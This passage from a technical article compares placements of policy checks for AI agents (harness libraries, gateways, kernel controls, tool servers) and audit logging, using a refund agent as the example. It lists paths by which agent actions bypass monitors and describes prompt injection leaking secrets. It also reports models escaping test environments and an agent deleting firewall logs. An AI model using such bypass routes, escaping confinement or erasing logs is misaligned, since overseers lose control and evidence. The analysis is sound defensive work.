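The kernel result differs more sharply from the table. In the table, the kernel position checks tool calls over both HTTP and stdio, but ActPlane checked none of the seven. Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirmed their predictions, and they attribute the difference to the hooks ActPlane installs. So 13 is an upper limit for a control that monitors every relevant event, not a figure for any product they tested. A kernel control can also be difficult to install. ActPlane loaded on one of the three Linux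 kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

The list of paths may also be incomplete. The researchers developed it from real harnesses in discussion with two AI models, each of which proposed its own list and reviewed the others. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it can't rule out a sixteenth path. No model chose the actions in the runs, so the runs don't show how often a working agent would take each path.

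### What combining placements adds

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements above the kernel gives a policy more information but no more coverage. This holds for five paths that, in their analysis, every design above the kernel misses:

- file and network operations that the harness's own code performs
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
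- processes that outlive their tool call
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

If none of these designs checks a path, putting several of them together won't check it either.

The conclusion doesn't hold for the other ten paths. Harness checks cover five of them, and forced egress with the widest gateway checks or prevents four. Harness checks miss direct connections, which forced egress prevents, so a deployment with both would check or prevent at least six. None of the eight designs combines the two, because the one that joins harness checks to a gateway leaves out forced egress.

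The table also appears to understate what a gateway adds to harness checks. In the table, a gateway alone may check nested calls and non-tool requests, depending on the setup. Adding harness checks shouldn't reduce that coverage, but the table lists both paths as bypassed when the same gateway is combined with harness checks.

Claude Code shows why two placements can cover more actions than one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, in the harness's process, and permission rules in the harness control them. The shell and the file tools can reach the same files. In its guidance for users, the University of Vermont warns that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

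*SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for measuring how different methods affect software work, includes a direct test of such a gap. Its developers used an operating-system sandbox to keep an agent away from certain files, then found that the harness's file tool ran outside the sandbox. They turned the sandbox's list of 11 protected paths into 132 permission rules for the harness's tools and tested the rules by putting a marker in a protected file. Without the rules, the marker appeared in the agent's final message. With them, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file, and the marker appeared nowhere in the transcript.

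This result also casts doubt on one entry in guardscope's table. Toyoda and colleagues list Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of direct operations that harness checks miss. But those tools start with a tool call, which Anthropic's permission rules can block. A harness check can't follow the individual operations that the tool's code performs after the call is approved. For a harness with such rules, the table probably understates what in-process checks can catch.

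A company can also avoid the split by putting the whole agent process inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic says this restricts the file tools, tool servers and hooks as well as the shell. But it warns that if the container allows any network access, the agent can still leak data it can read.

### Wider coverage, less detail

The placements that cover the most paths have the least information about each action:

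| Placement | What it can read | What it receives for the $620 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool name, arguments and session | `issue_refund`, an amount of 620, and the customer's message about the broken machine |
| Gateway | The contents and headers of a request | `issue_refund` and an amount of 620 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and the history of processes | A connection to the refund server |

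Toyoda and colleagues rate the in-process policy engine lower than the harness's own checks because the engine received argument values but not the tool's name or the session. This limit comes from how that engine connects to the harness, not from its placement inside the process. Microsoft's engine, for example, receives both the argument values and the tool's name.

A kernel control also has to separate the agent's activity from everything else on the machine. A backup program and the agent's shell may open the same customer file, and the file-open event alone doesn't show which tool call, if any, caused it.

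For some questions, though, the lower position has the better information. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, compare a check on tool calls with a sandbox:

| Action | Check on the tool call | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the call | The file that the path leads to |
| Send data to a service | The service's name and the data | The network destination |
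| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections the command tries to use |

A check on the tool call examines the model's request, while the sandbox handles the actions the program then attempts. For an HTTP request, the tool call is more informative because it includes the data. For a shell command, the sandbox usually provides more information.

Being able to read a request's data doesn't help a check stop leaks if its rule ignores that data. Singh and Srinivasa gave an agent the job of uploading a status report to an approved service. A sandbox without network access stopped the attacks they tried, but it also blocked the report. They then let a program outside the sandbox deliver any request that the tool-call check had approved. The reports arrived again, but so did secrets that hidden instructions had told the agent to include. The check could have read the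 data, but its rule covered only the destination. The study was small and used one model, so its success rates don't mean much, but any rule that covers only the destination will miss secrets sent to an approved service.

A more careful check can also use more than the text of a shell command. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that works out which program a command will run and which files it will affect, following each path to the real file. It doesn't guess about commands it can't interpret. Jing ran 65 test commands and compared the file system before and after each one. Without the gate, 25 commands had effects outside the permitted area, compared with none when the gate was used. The gate blocked no harmless commands.

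Jing's gate did much better than the tool-level checks in Zheng and colleagues' test of ActPlane, which caught almost no indirect violations. The comparison is loose, since Jing designed both the gate and the test, and the commands were different. Still, it suggests that tool-level checks are weak partly because they examine so little. But Jing's gate can't detect effects outside the file system or carry information from one command to the next, so it wouldn't enforce the shop's rule on customer records.

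### The refund rule needs one path

The shop's three rules differ in how much coverage and detail they need. The $500 rule needs a lot of detail about a single path. A gateway can read the refund amount, and every refund passes through it if the refund server rejects all other callers. The tool servers do this in *Mandato* (2026), a design for a proxy that checks tool calls. The gateway misses most of guardscope's 15 paths, but that doesn't matter for this rule.

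A check in the harness can also read the amount, and it can show an employee the conversation behind the request. However, the approval features built into agent frameworks have a gap that guardscope doesn't measure. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held only that action, and any others the model had requested in the same step went ahead in the meantime.

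Suppose the shop's model requests the $620 refund and, at the same time, a case note recording it as paid. The harness holds the refund for an employee to approve but writes the note. If the employee then refuses the refund, the note is already wrong. The employee can easily correct a case note, but could not easily correct an email sent to the customer.

Khan also ran live models on one unmodified framework, and an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time the model requested actions in the risky combination. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear. The shop might therefore use such a feature for months before noticing the problem.

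Resuming after the pause can also repeat actions the agent has already taken. LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, as described in its documentation. Three of the other frameworks keep the completed work. At the shop, a $480 refund issued just before the pause could go out again when the employee approves the larger one. The refund server could prevent this by refusing a second payment for the same order.

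Khan's remedy is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. While one action awaits approval, the program holds all others from the same run. It stopped every violation in the tests and added about 1 ms to each change. This works only if every action goes through the program. Khan uses the kernel to force network traffic through it, but actions that use shared files or local channels can still bypass it.

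### The other two rules need many

The rule on approved hosts needs wide coverage but little detail, because a connection's address is enough to decide whether to allow it. Harness checks suit this rule poorly because they miss connections that a running program opens. Forced egress with the gateway's list of hosts suits it well, and in guardscope's runs it prevented both direct connections. The shop should apply the restriction to the whole machine or container, not just the agent's processes, because a scheduler runs its jobs outside those processes.

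The rule on customer records is the hardest to enforce because it requires knowing both where data is going and whether it is sensitive. A record can leave in a tool call, a prompt to an outside model or a connection opened by a script. The harness can recognise a record that a tool returns, but it may never receive one that a script reads. The gateway can inspect outgoing text for records, but it may miss any that the model has reworded. ActPlane's labels can follow a record from file to file, but they don't show whether a particular message contains it.

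No combination of these fully meets the first requirement for this rule. The shop could give the agent only the record of the customer it is serving, so that a leak would expose one customer instead of all of them.

### Listing the paths an agent has

Many controls deny any action that no rule allows. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) points out that this default applies only to actions that reach the policy engine, so the engine makes no decision about actions that take another route. The paper recommends an audit that lists every path through which an agent can change something outside its own boundary.

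The shop could start with guardscope's list and cross off the routes its agent doesn't have. It could then add the less obvious routes that *ZeroGate* (2026) names, such as retries and alternative credentials. *ZeroGate* also proposes that a company leave uncovered routes out of any claim about what its control enforces. A trial in which the control only records its decisions can help find missing routes, but it can't show that the control would have prevented anything.

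The shop can check each remaining path, block it or remove the tool that opens it. If customer service rarely needs the shell, the shop could remove it, and the agent would lose its ordinary means of running scripts and background processes and scheduling jobs. Without installing another control, the shop would then have far fewer paths to check.

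## What protects the check from the agent it governs

A check that sees every action can still fail if the agent can change it. The reference monitor's other two requirements address this danger. The programs it controls must not be able to alter the check, and the check must be small enough for people to verify. A library is safe from an agent that can only request tool calls, but not from one that can run code in the library's process. A gateway is safe from both if the agent has no other way to reach the tools. But an attacker who takes over the gateway gains much more than one who takes over a single agent.

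### Three threat models

A threat model states what an attacker can and can't do. Three of them bring out the differences between the placements:

1. **Misled agent.** The model makes mistakes or follows an attacker's instructions, but it can act only by requesting tool calls. The harness's code works as its developers intended.
2. **Compromised process.** The attacker, or the model itself, can run code inside the harness's process. The way in might be a tool that runs model-written code there, a flaw in the harness, or a malicious package that a developer installed.
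3. **Compromised gateway.** The attacker controls the gateway, either through a flaw in it or through malicious code in the software the company installed to run it.

The following judgements come from how each placement works, not from tests:

| Placement | Misled agent | Compromised process | Compromised gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the harness | Holds for calls that pass through it | Fails | Still checks the agent, but the attacker can act without the agent |
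| Gateway, if the agent also has the tools' keys | Holds for calls that pass through it | Fails if the agent can reach the tools directly | Fails |
| Gateway, if only the gateway has the keys | Holds | Holds, and limits the agent to what the policy allows | Fails, and the attacker gets the keys |
| Kernel-level control | Holds for the files, programs and connections it covers | Holds unless the attacker also defeats the kernel | Still restricts the agent's machine, but not a gateway elsewhere |
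| Limit in the tool server | Holds | Holds | Holds |

A compromised dependency can override a safety library in the agent's process because it runs as code in that process, whereas a prompt injection only changes what the model requests. If a hidden instruction leads the shop's model to request a $620 refund, the library refuses the request just as it would if the model had made it by mistake. The injection endangers the library only if one of the agent's tools lets the model run code in the process or change the files the library depends on. People who argue for gateways sometimes treat a misled agent and a compromised process as the same problem. Traefik, for example, claims that if controls are libraries in the agent's process, "a prompt injection or compromised dependency can override them".

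### Why a library can't defend itself

The operating system normally stops one process from changing another's memory, but it sets no such boundary inside a process. In a Python program, for example, code from any installed package can usually change the program's other functions and data.

When a developer uses Microsoft's toolkit as a library, the policy engine, its loaded rules and the hook that calls it are all in the agent's memory. Even if the toolkit has no bugs, code running there could change the $500 limit or send a refund request without calling the engine. Microsoft quotes its fastest speed for "single-process deployments", in which the agent and the engine share a process.

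The shop's shell is a borderline case. Each command runs in its own process, so it does not share the harness's memory. But it usually runs under the same user account as the harness and can change the same files. In jordanselig's sample application, the harness reads its policy from a file when it starts. If the agent's account can write to that file, a command could loosen the rules that apply after the next restart.

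The shop can prevent this by having a different account own the policy file and the harness's code, so that the agent's account can read them but not change them. This takes very little effort, but it doesn't protect keys that the agent's account can read or help if the attacker is already running code inside the harness.

### What separate containers protect

Defenders of in-process checks can reply that a company doesn't have to run everything together. It can put the policy engine in its own container, run the tools in other processes, and confine the whole agent, as Microsoft advises. Each kind of separation protects something different:

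| Separation | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent in a container | The host machine and the other agents on it | The library, which is in the container with the agent |
| The policy engine in a second container | The engine and its rules | The hook in the harness that carries out the decision |
| Tools in separate processes | The harness's memory, from faults in a tool's code | Any tool that accepts requests without checking who sent them |

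If the engine runs in a second container, an attacker inside the harness can't raise the $500 limit. But the harness still has to call the engine and enforce its decision, and a compromised harness may do neither.

Running the refund tool on a separate server is more useful, because the harness then can't pay the customer by itself. It has to send a request to the refund server, which can require something the harness can't produce alone. For example, the engine could sign each approval, naming the order and the amount, and the server could refuse any refund without a valid signature. The refund server would then be an enforcement point, and an attacker would gain nothing by skipping the library's check. Without such a requirement, the server will accept refund requests from anyone who has its key.

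### The agent's keys

Much of the dispute is therefore about who holds the credentials. An agent can bypass the gateway unless the company forces all of the agent's outbound traffic through it or keeps the tools' keys only in the gateway.

Relying on the network alone is risky because isolation has failed even at a leading AI company. OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments before breaching Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September the company paused work on its most capable models after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists "defense in depth" among its remedies, meaning further protections for when one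 fails. Keeping keys away from the agent is one such protection, because an agent that gets past the network block still has no key the refund server will accept.

Microsoft says its toolkit doesn't track which keys an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends, which leaves both jobs to the developer. In Microsoft's example, an agent receives a token for an email service, finishes the email task and starts an unrelated one. The token still works, so anyone who takes over the agent during the second task can also send email. Microsoft suggests using short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager and says it is building automatic revocation between tasks.

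Errico argues that a broader problem is that companies often give agents more access than the work requires, such as administrator rights over a whole workspace for a tool that manages calendars. He argues that even perfect checks based on context will fail if the agent's identity is too powerful.

Some tools require no key. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, surveyed 7,973 remote MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Operators of servers without authentication have to add it or restrict who can connect before a gateway's keys are of any use.

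### A narrower token for each task

Agents that delegate work can spread a powerful credential. In a simple setup, the main agent passes its own token to each sub-agent. This is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so even a sub-agent with one small job gets all of the main agent's access.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues a narrower token for each job. It stands between agents and tools, as a gateway does. They assume an attacker may control everything the model writes, and they ask how much damage the agent can then do. Suppose the shop's main agent asks a sub-agent to refund order 4417:

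1. The main agent already has a token that traces back to a person's login and lists what the agent may do.
2. It asks the broker to exchange this for a token that covers only the refund tool and order 4417. The broker will not add any permission that the first token lacks.
3. The broker ties the new token to the sub-agent's workload identity, a cryptographic proof of which program is making a request, and gives the token a short life.
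4. When the sub-agent calls the refund tool, the broker checks the token's signature, owner, expiry and limits, and whether anyone has revoked it. No language model takes part in the decision.

If A(x) is the set of actions that x may take, the exchange guarantees that

A(person) ⊇ A(main agent) ⊇ A(sub-agent)

Permissions can shrink at each step but never grow. Revoking the main agent's token also disables the sub-agent's.

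Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a shared bearer token, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions every time. With the broker, it could take only the actions its job required, an average of 1.5.

The size of that drop depends on the environment the researchers built. In a company with twice as many possible actions, the first figure would double and the second would stay the same. The broker's real advantage is that giving the main agent more tools does not increase what a compromised sub-agent can do.

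One action may still be enough to cause harm. An attacker who controls the sub-agent can refund order 4417 even if the customer is owed nothing. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can do so only when the action falls outside the narrowed token. The broker also represents each action as a tool and a resource, so the shop would need to add the $500 limit, perhaps in a policy engine working with the broker, a combination Dantuluri and Sundi suggest.

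Tying the token to the sub-agent's identity makes a stolen token useless on another machine. But in one test, the researchers also gave the attacker the victim's identity, and the token worked. Someone running code inside the sub-agent's process could probably use both. The tie to an identity would not help then, though the token's narrow permissions would still limit the damage.

### What the broker study compared

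Dantuluri and Sundi also checked whether common frameworks confine agents by default. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and LangGraph carried out calls outside the agent's assigned job. They read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen without running it and found no built-in confinement either. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, so the lack of confinement is not a defect in the frameworks, and developers have to add it themselves.

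For MCP, Dantuluri and Sundi analyzed the specification. Its authorization rules tie each token to one server, so an agent can't use its file server token at the refund server. But the rules don't narrow an agent's permissions when it delegates to another agent, so Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP's protection as partial.

They mainly compared the broker with a basic runtime they wrote to represent common practice, in which the model itself decides whether an action is permitted. All four kinds of attack they tried succeeded against that runtime, and the broker blocked all four. This is good evidence for taking the decision away from the model, but, like Microsoft's red-team test, it doesn't compare different places to put the check.

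The study used no live model, and the researchers have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. Their company sells a product based on the same principles.

### What happened to LiteLLM

Moving keys and decisions into a gateway protects them from the agent, but the company then has to trust the gateway. The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 is a useful test of that trust because developers can include LiteLLM in an application as a library or run it as a separate gateway, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains.

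In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer give the company's understanding of how the attack happened (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy, a scanner that looks for security problems, without specifying a version. A compromised version then ran in the same environment as LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials and could read them. On March 24, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

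These versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets on the machines they reached. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to it.

LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits that count better. Developers install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute on average, so 40 minutes would normally produce about 68,000 downloads, even if all of them fetched a malicious version.

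Companies running LiteLLM's official gateway image were not affected, because the image pins its package versions. Customers of its hosted service were also unaffected. People who installed the package from PyPI that day without pinning a version were at risk. Some may not have known they were installing it, because an agent framework or tool server could install LiteLLM as a dependency.

### Whether the attack counts against libraries or gateways

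Traefik published its argument for controls outside the agent's runtime the day after the attack, but LiteLLM's account supports only part of that argument. The official gateway was unaffected because it used fixed package versions, not because it ran in a separate process. A company that built its own gateway image from the latest PyPI package that day faced the same danger as one that used LiteLLM as a library. Both malicious versions carried their code in the gateway's main server file.

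Both placements are therefore vulnerable to the attack. Malicious code in a library runs in the same process as the agent and any check there, so it can take whatever secrets the agent holds. In a gateway, it can't access the agent's memory, but it may obtain the keys to every model and tool the gateway serves.

If the shop's agent had loaded a malicious version, there would have been much less to steal if a gateway kept the real keys. Forced egress would have blocked the connection to the look-alike address because it would not be on the shop's list of permitted destinations. If the gateway had loaded the malicious version, the refund server's key would have been at risk. Forced egress usually lets the gateway connect to the outside world, so the gateway needs its own short list.

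Two later flaws count only against the gateway. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* describes one that let people without an account read the gateway's database and possibly change it, giving them access to the credentials the gateway manages. On May 8, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. About a month later, Help Net Security reported that attackers were exploiting the other flaw, which let anyone with an ordinary user's key run commands on the gateway's machine.

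These flaws also complicate the usual advice to pin each package to a specific version. After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to stay on a known safe version, such as 1.82.6. That version was free of the malicious code, but it had the database flaw, which affected releases from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7. A company that followed the advice and then stopped updating would have remained open to an attack through that flaw.

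PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases, but still scanning for known flaws so that urgent fixes are not delayed. Waiting three days would have avoided both malicious versions, because PyPI quarantined them within hours.

### Small enough to verify

The flaw that let users run commands was in a feature for previewing a tool server before saving its settings. That feature has no part in deciding whether to allow a call, but a mistake in it could expose the whole gateway. The trusted computing base is all the code that has to work correctly for a protection to hold, and it is usually much larger than the check itself.

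A library's trusted computing base includes the harness and every package loaded with it, so a refund rule of a few lines may depend on far more code than anyone at the shop will read. A gateway's trusted computing base excludes the agent, which is a large improvement, but includes the gateway's routing, billing and administration features. A kernel-level control depends on the whole Linux kernel, but so do libraries and gateways that run on Linux, which means the kernel adds less to the total than its size suggests.

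The broker comes closest to meeting the requirement. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote it in about 160 lines of Python with no outside packages, so one person could read all of it in a day. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens they tried. A random guess has almost no chance of matching a proper signature, so the second result mainly shows that the broker handles malformed tokens safely. Reading the code would provide better evidence, but the researchers have not released it. The broker also relies on a separate system to issue workload identities, and anyone who obtained its signing secret could create a token for any action.

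A product built around such a core is much larger. VotalAI's own gateway adds routing, rate limits, content filters and monitoring. Dantuluri and Sundi name LiteLLM among its components, though this does not mean the March attack affected the gateway. Verifying the 160 lines would therefore establish little about the product as a whole.

A company can keep the critical part small by separating it from everything else. Dholakia and Jaff are doing this with LiteLLM's build system. Tests, security scans and publishing will run in isolated environments, so a compromised scanner should no longer be able to read the publishing credentials. The shop could keep the refund key in a small tool gateway, apart from the larger one that handles model traffic. The shop could also enforce the $10,000 daily limit in the refund server, so an attacker who controlled the gateway could steal no more than $10,000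 a day through refunds.

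## What the audit record can prove

When a customer disputes a refund, or an attacker gets into an agent, the shop will turn to its logs to find out what happened. A log can support four claims about an action, and each needs different evidence:

1. **Attempt.** The agent asked for the action.
2. **Permission.** The control allowed it.
3. **Effect.** The action changed something, such as the balance on a customer's card.
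4. **Completeness.** The agent took no other action.

A control's own log is good evidence of what an agent attempted and what the control permitted. The best evidence of an action's effect usually comes from the system that carried it out. It is hardest to show that the log is complete, because it doesn't record actions that bypassed the control.

| Log | Attempt | Permission | Effect | Completeness |
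|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the harness | Yes, for calls that reach its hook | Yes | Only the tool's reply | No |
| Gateway | Yes, for requests that reach it | Yes | Only the server's reply | Only for tools that accept no other caller |
| Kernel-level control | Only operations on files, programs and connections | Yes, for those operations | Often, for changes on the same machine | Only for the events it monitors |
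| Refund server | Yes, for requests that reach it | Only its own acceptance | Yes, for refunds | Yes, for refunds |

The kernel's record is useful mainly as a check on the others, which is how Toyoda and colleagues used it.

### Attempts and outcomes

Microsoft says its toolkit's audit trail records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded in the outside world. In its example, an agent calls a web service that returns a success code but sends stale data. The toolkit accurately logs the action as allowed and executed, even though the agent didn't get what it needed.

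Errico distinguishes an action's output, which is the value the tool returns, from its effect, which is the change it makes. A tool can report success when nothing has changed, or report an error after making the change. A library inside the agent's process and a network gateway receive the same reply, and both normally log only that output, so neither log proves what the effect was.

Microsoft suggests that developers validate results in their own code and track how often actions succeed. A success rate can reveal a failing tool, but it can't settle a dispute about a single refund. Microsoft is also building hooks that check the state of the world after an action, and a log field with the values "succeeded", "failed" and "unknown". The shop could use such a hook to query the refund server and check whether it had made the payment.

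With Microsoft's engine, an "allowed" entry may only mean that a developer forgot to load the policies. The shop's log should therefore name the matching rule and the policy version in force.

### One refund in three logs

Suppose an employee approves the $620 refund for the broken espresso machine. The gateway forwards the request and the refund server pays the customer, but the server's reply gets lost on the network. After ten seconds the gateway stops waiting and returns an error to the harness.

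| Log | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Library | The customer's message, the call for $620, the rule, the employee's approval and an error | Whether the customer received the money |
| Gateway | The agent's identity, the call for $620, the decision to allow it and a timeout | The reason for the refund, and whether the server paid it |
| Refund server | A payment of $620 to the customer's card | The conversation, the approval and possibly the agent's identity |

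Someone who read only the library's log would probably conclude that the refund had failed, and might issue it again. The refund server's log shows the payment, but if the gateway attaches a shared credential, the server may record only the gateway as the caller. The server's log also shows only that the shop sent the money, while the evidence that it arrived is in the bank's records for the customer's account.

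An investigator could try to match the three entries by time and amount. That works for an unusual sum like $620, but not for two $480 refunds in the same minute. To solve this, the gateway can generate an identifier for each request, pass it to the refund server, and return it to the harness with the result or error, so that all three logs contain it.

The gateway should generate the identifier itself. Sasidharan and colleagues configured PayPal's gateway to ignore any identifier a client supplies, because PayPal uses the identifier to remove duplicate records. If a client could choose the identifier, it could reuse an old one, and PayPal's system might then discard the new record as a duplicate.

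With the identifier in place, the shop can compare the gateway's log with the refund server's every night:

- If the gateway allowed a refund and the server has no payment, the refund probably failed.
- If the server has a payment and the gateway has no entry, the request bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost its record.
- If the server has two payments with one identifier, it paid twice.

Finding a gateway entry for every payment is good evidence that the record of refunds is complete. It provides no evidence about emails, files or shell commands, which would each need a separate comparison.

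### How PayPal lost usage records

The comparison works only if the logs keep their entries, and PayPal's original design did not. Sasidharan and colleagues describe how the gateway's control service, which checks identities and budgets, used to put each usage event into a queue in its own memory and send it on later. It lost events in four situations:

- The queue was full.
- The service had tried to send the event several times and given up.
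- The service's pod was shutting down.
- The client disconnected before the token counts arrived at the end of the answer.

These losses were silent, so a missing event looked the same as a request that nobody had made.

PayPal moved the durable record to the access log of Envoy, the proxy that carries the traffic. Envoy logs every request, even when the client disconnects, the gateway refuses the request or the control service is down. The control service still works out who made the request and what it cost, but it now attaches those facts to Envoy's entry instead of sending them itself. It does the same for refused requests, so PayPal can investigate them. During the change, PayPal ran the old and new systems in parallel and compared their records.

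Envoy prints each entry as a line of text, and the machine stores it on disk. A separate program then forwards the line to a log service, which passes it to PayPal's data warehouse. The forwarding program may send a line twice, and PayPal removes duplicates when it reads the data.

Envoy can still lose a few seconds of entries if it crashes before writing them. If the whole machine fails, PayPal can lose a few seconds of lines that the forwarding program hadn't sent. Envoy writes interim entries for long answers, but only the final entry includes token counts, so a crash mid-answer would leave a record without them.

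A record can also be saved with important parts missing. Envoy discards information from the control service unless its configuration lists that information as acceptable. Without that setting, every column that depended on the information was empty, including the caller's identity. Only an end-to-end test with a real copy of Envoy caught the mistake.

PayPal's experience is a reason to write the record in the component that carries the action, since that component handles requests the others never receive. But PayPal designed this record for billing and analysis, where losing a few seconds of entries does little harm. The same loss could matter much more in a refund log, because an attacker who crashed the gateway just after a fraudulent refund might erase the evidence.

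The shop could have its tool gateway save an entry to disk before it forwards a refund, and another when the reply arrives. If the second entry was missing, staff would know to check the refund server. Saving the entries would add a few milliseconds to each refund. The refund server can do better by saving the payment record and its audit entry in a single database transaction, so that neither exists without the other. PayPal saves its policy changes and their audit entries this way.

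### Hash chains and signed receipts

A record that reaches the disk is still open to later editing. Hash chains and signatures don't prevent this, but they make it detectable.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry covers the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. If rₙ is entry number n and H is the hash function, then

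hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 40 from $620 to $62, the stored h₄₀ no longer matches the entry. If they recalculate h₄₀, then h₄₁ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later fingerprint or delete the most recent entries. The shop needs to regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that neither the agent nor the gateway can change. It can then detect any change to the entries that fingerprint covers.

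A digital signature ties an entry to a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Errico's specification requires a signed receipt for every action, including refused ones. An auditor must be able to verify the signature offline, without access to the company's systems. A simplified receipt for the $620 refund might contain:

```
action:     issue_refund, amount 620, 14:09:31
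context:    session 88, customer reports a broken machine
identity:   customer, service account, agent 7, its permissions
decision:   approval required, rule "refunds over $500"
approval:   M. Ortiz, approved, 14:09:30
outcome:    error, no reply within 10 seconds
signature:  (covers all of the above)
```

This receipt would have a valid signature and unaltered contents, but the outcome it records would still mislead a reader, because the customer has the money. A signature shows who signed the entry and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the entry was true when the control wrote it.

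A false entry can have a valid signature. If a library signs receipts inside the agent's process, an attacker running code there may be able to sign false entries with its key. The attacker may not need false entries, though. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a procurement agent with far more access than it needs. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The log records every action under the trusted agent's identity, so it looks legitimate and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

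Signatures also do little to show that the record is complete. Each one covers a single receipt, so if someone deletes a receipt, the others remain valid. Errico recommends a hash chain for each session's history but does not require it, and he leaves chained storage of the receipts themselves to future research. Each receipt must include the session's history up to that point, which offers some protection because a later receipt should mention an action whose own receipt is missing. This wouldn't help if someone deleted the last receipt of a session, or all of them.

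Errico also says that a busy system may need to sign receipts in batches or generate them in the background, while still deciding on each action before it runs. A receipt held only in memory can be lost in a crash, much as PayPal's usage events were, and signing or chaining receipts doesn't prevent that loss.

### What official texts ask for

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention signatures or hash chains.

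These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The logging duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that decided whether customers could buy on credit might be covered.

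Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute notes that companies using a high-risk system must also keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article mentions libraries, gateways or kernels. Where controls are placed may still affect who has to keep a log, because a provider doesn't control the records of a gateway that its customer runs. A provider that left all logging to its customers' gateways might also struggle to show that its own system can record events, as Article 12 requires.

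The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is more specific, but it is advice, not law. It wrote the guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The guidance recommends that companies:

- log each use of a tool, with its result, in a form people can read
- keep unified logs of the exchanges between agents
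- log changes to identities and privileges
- give agents no write access to logs

One of its scenarios shows why write access matters. An insider asks an agent that updates software to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to delete the logs. Another notice, published in July by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), mentions logging "actions and outcomes", which is more than Microsoft's toolkit records today.

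Zuplo, which sells a gateway, presents the guidance as a case for putting a gateway in front of an agent's tools. The guidance's recommendations on design, development and deployment don't call for a gateway. They call for "centralised policy decision points for each action", which describes the policy engine, and either a library or a gateway can query that.

Two other recommendations bear more directly on placement. The rule against write access counts against a log that a library keeps in files the agent can change. The library could instead send entries to a separate append-only store, although a compromised agent could still add false entries. The other recommendation, however, is for companies to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. A gateway can't do this alone because it receives only the traffic that leaves the agent. A company that followed both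 recommendations would probably collect records inside the agent and store them outside it.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

A fuller log is better evidence, but it also contains more personal information. The shop's prompts include customers' names, addresses and complaints, along with any records the agent has read. A model gateway that stored every prompt from every agent would hold a second copy of much of the customer database. An attacker who got into the gateway could read that copy, as could any employee with access to the logs.

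The volume would also be a problem. At roughly four characters per token, PayPal's daily traffic of 200 billion tokens is about 800 gigabytes of text. Much of it would be repeated, because coding agents resend the conversation with each request. The six agencies also warn that long, repetitive logs make it harder to find what matters.

PayPal's usage record contains the caller, the model, the token counts, the cost, the time and whether the request succeeded. It has no field for the text of prompts or answers. The service that calculates traffic statistics receives a copy of each message but doesn't save the contents. PayPal also redacts credentials from its request logs. The remaining data can still reveal a lot about how someone works, so PayPal stores it with restricted access.

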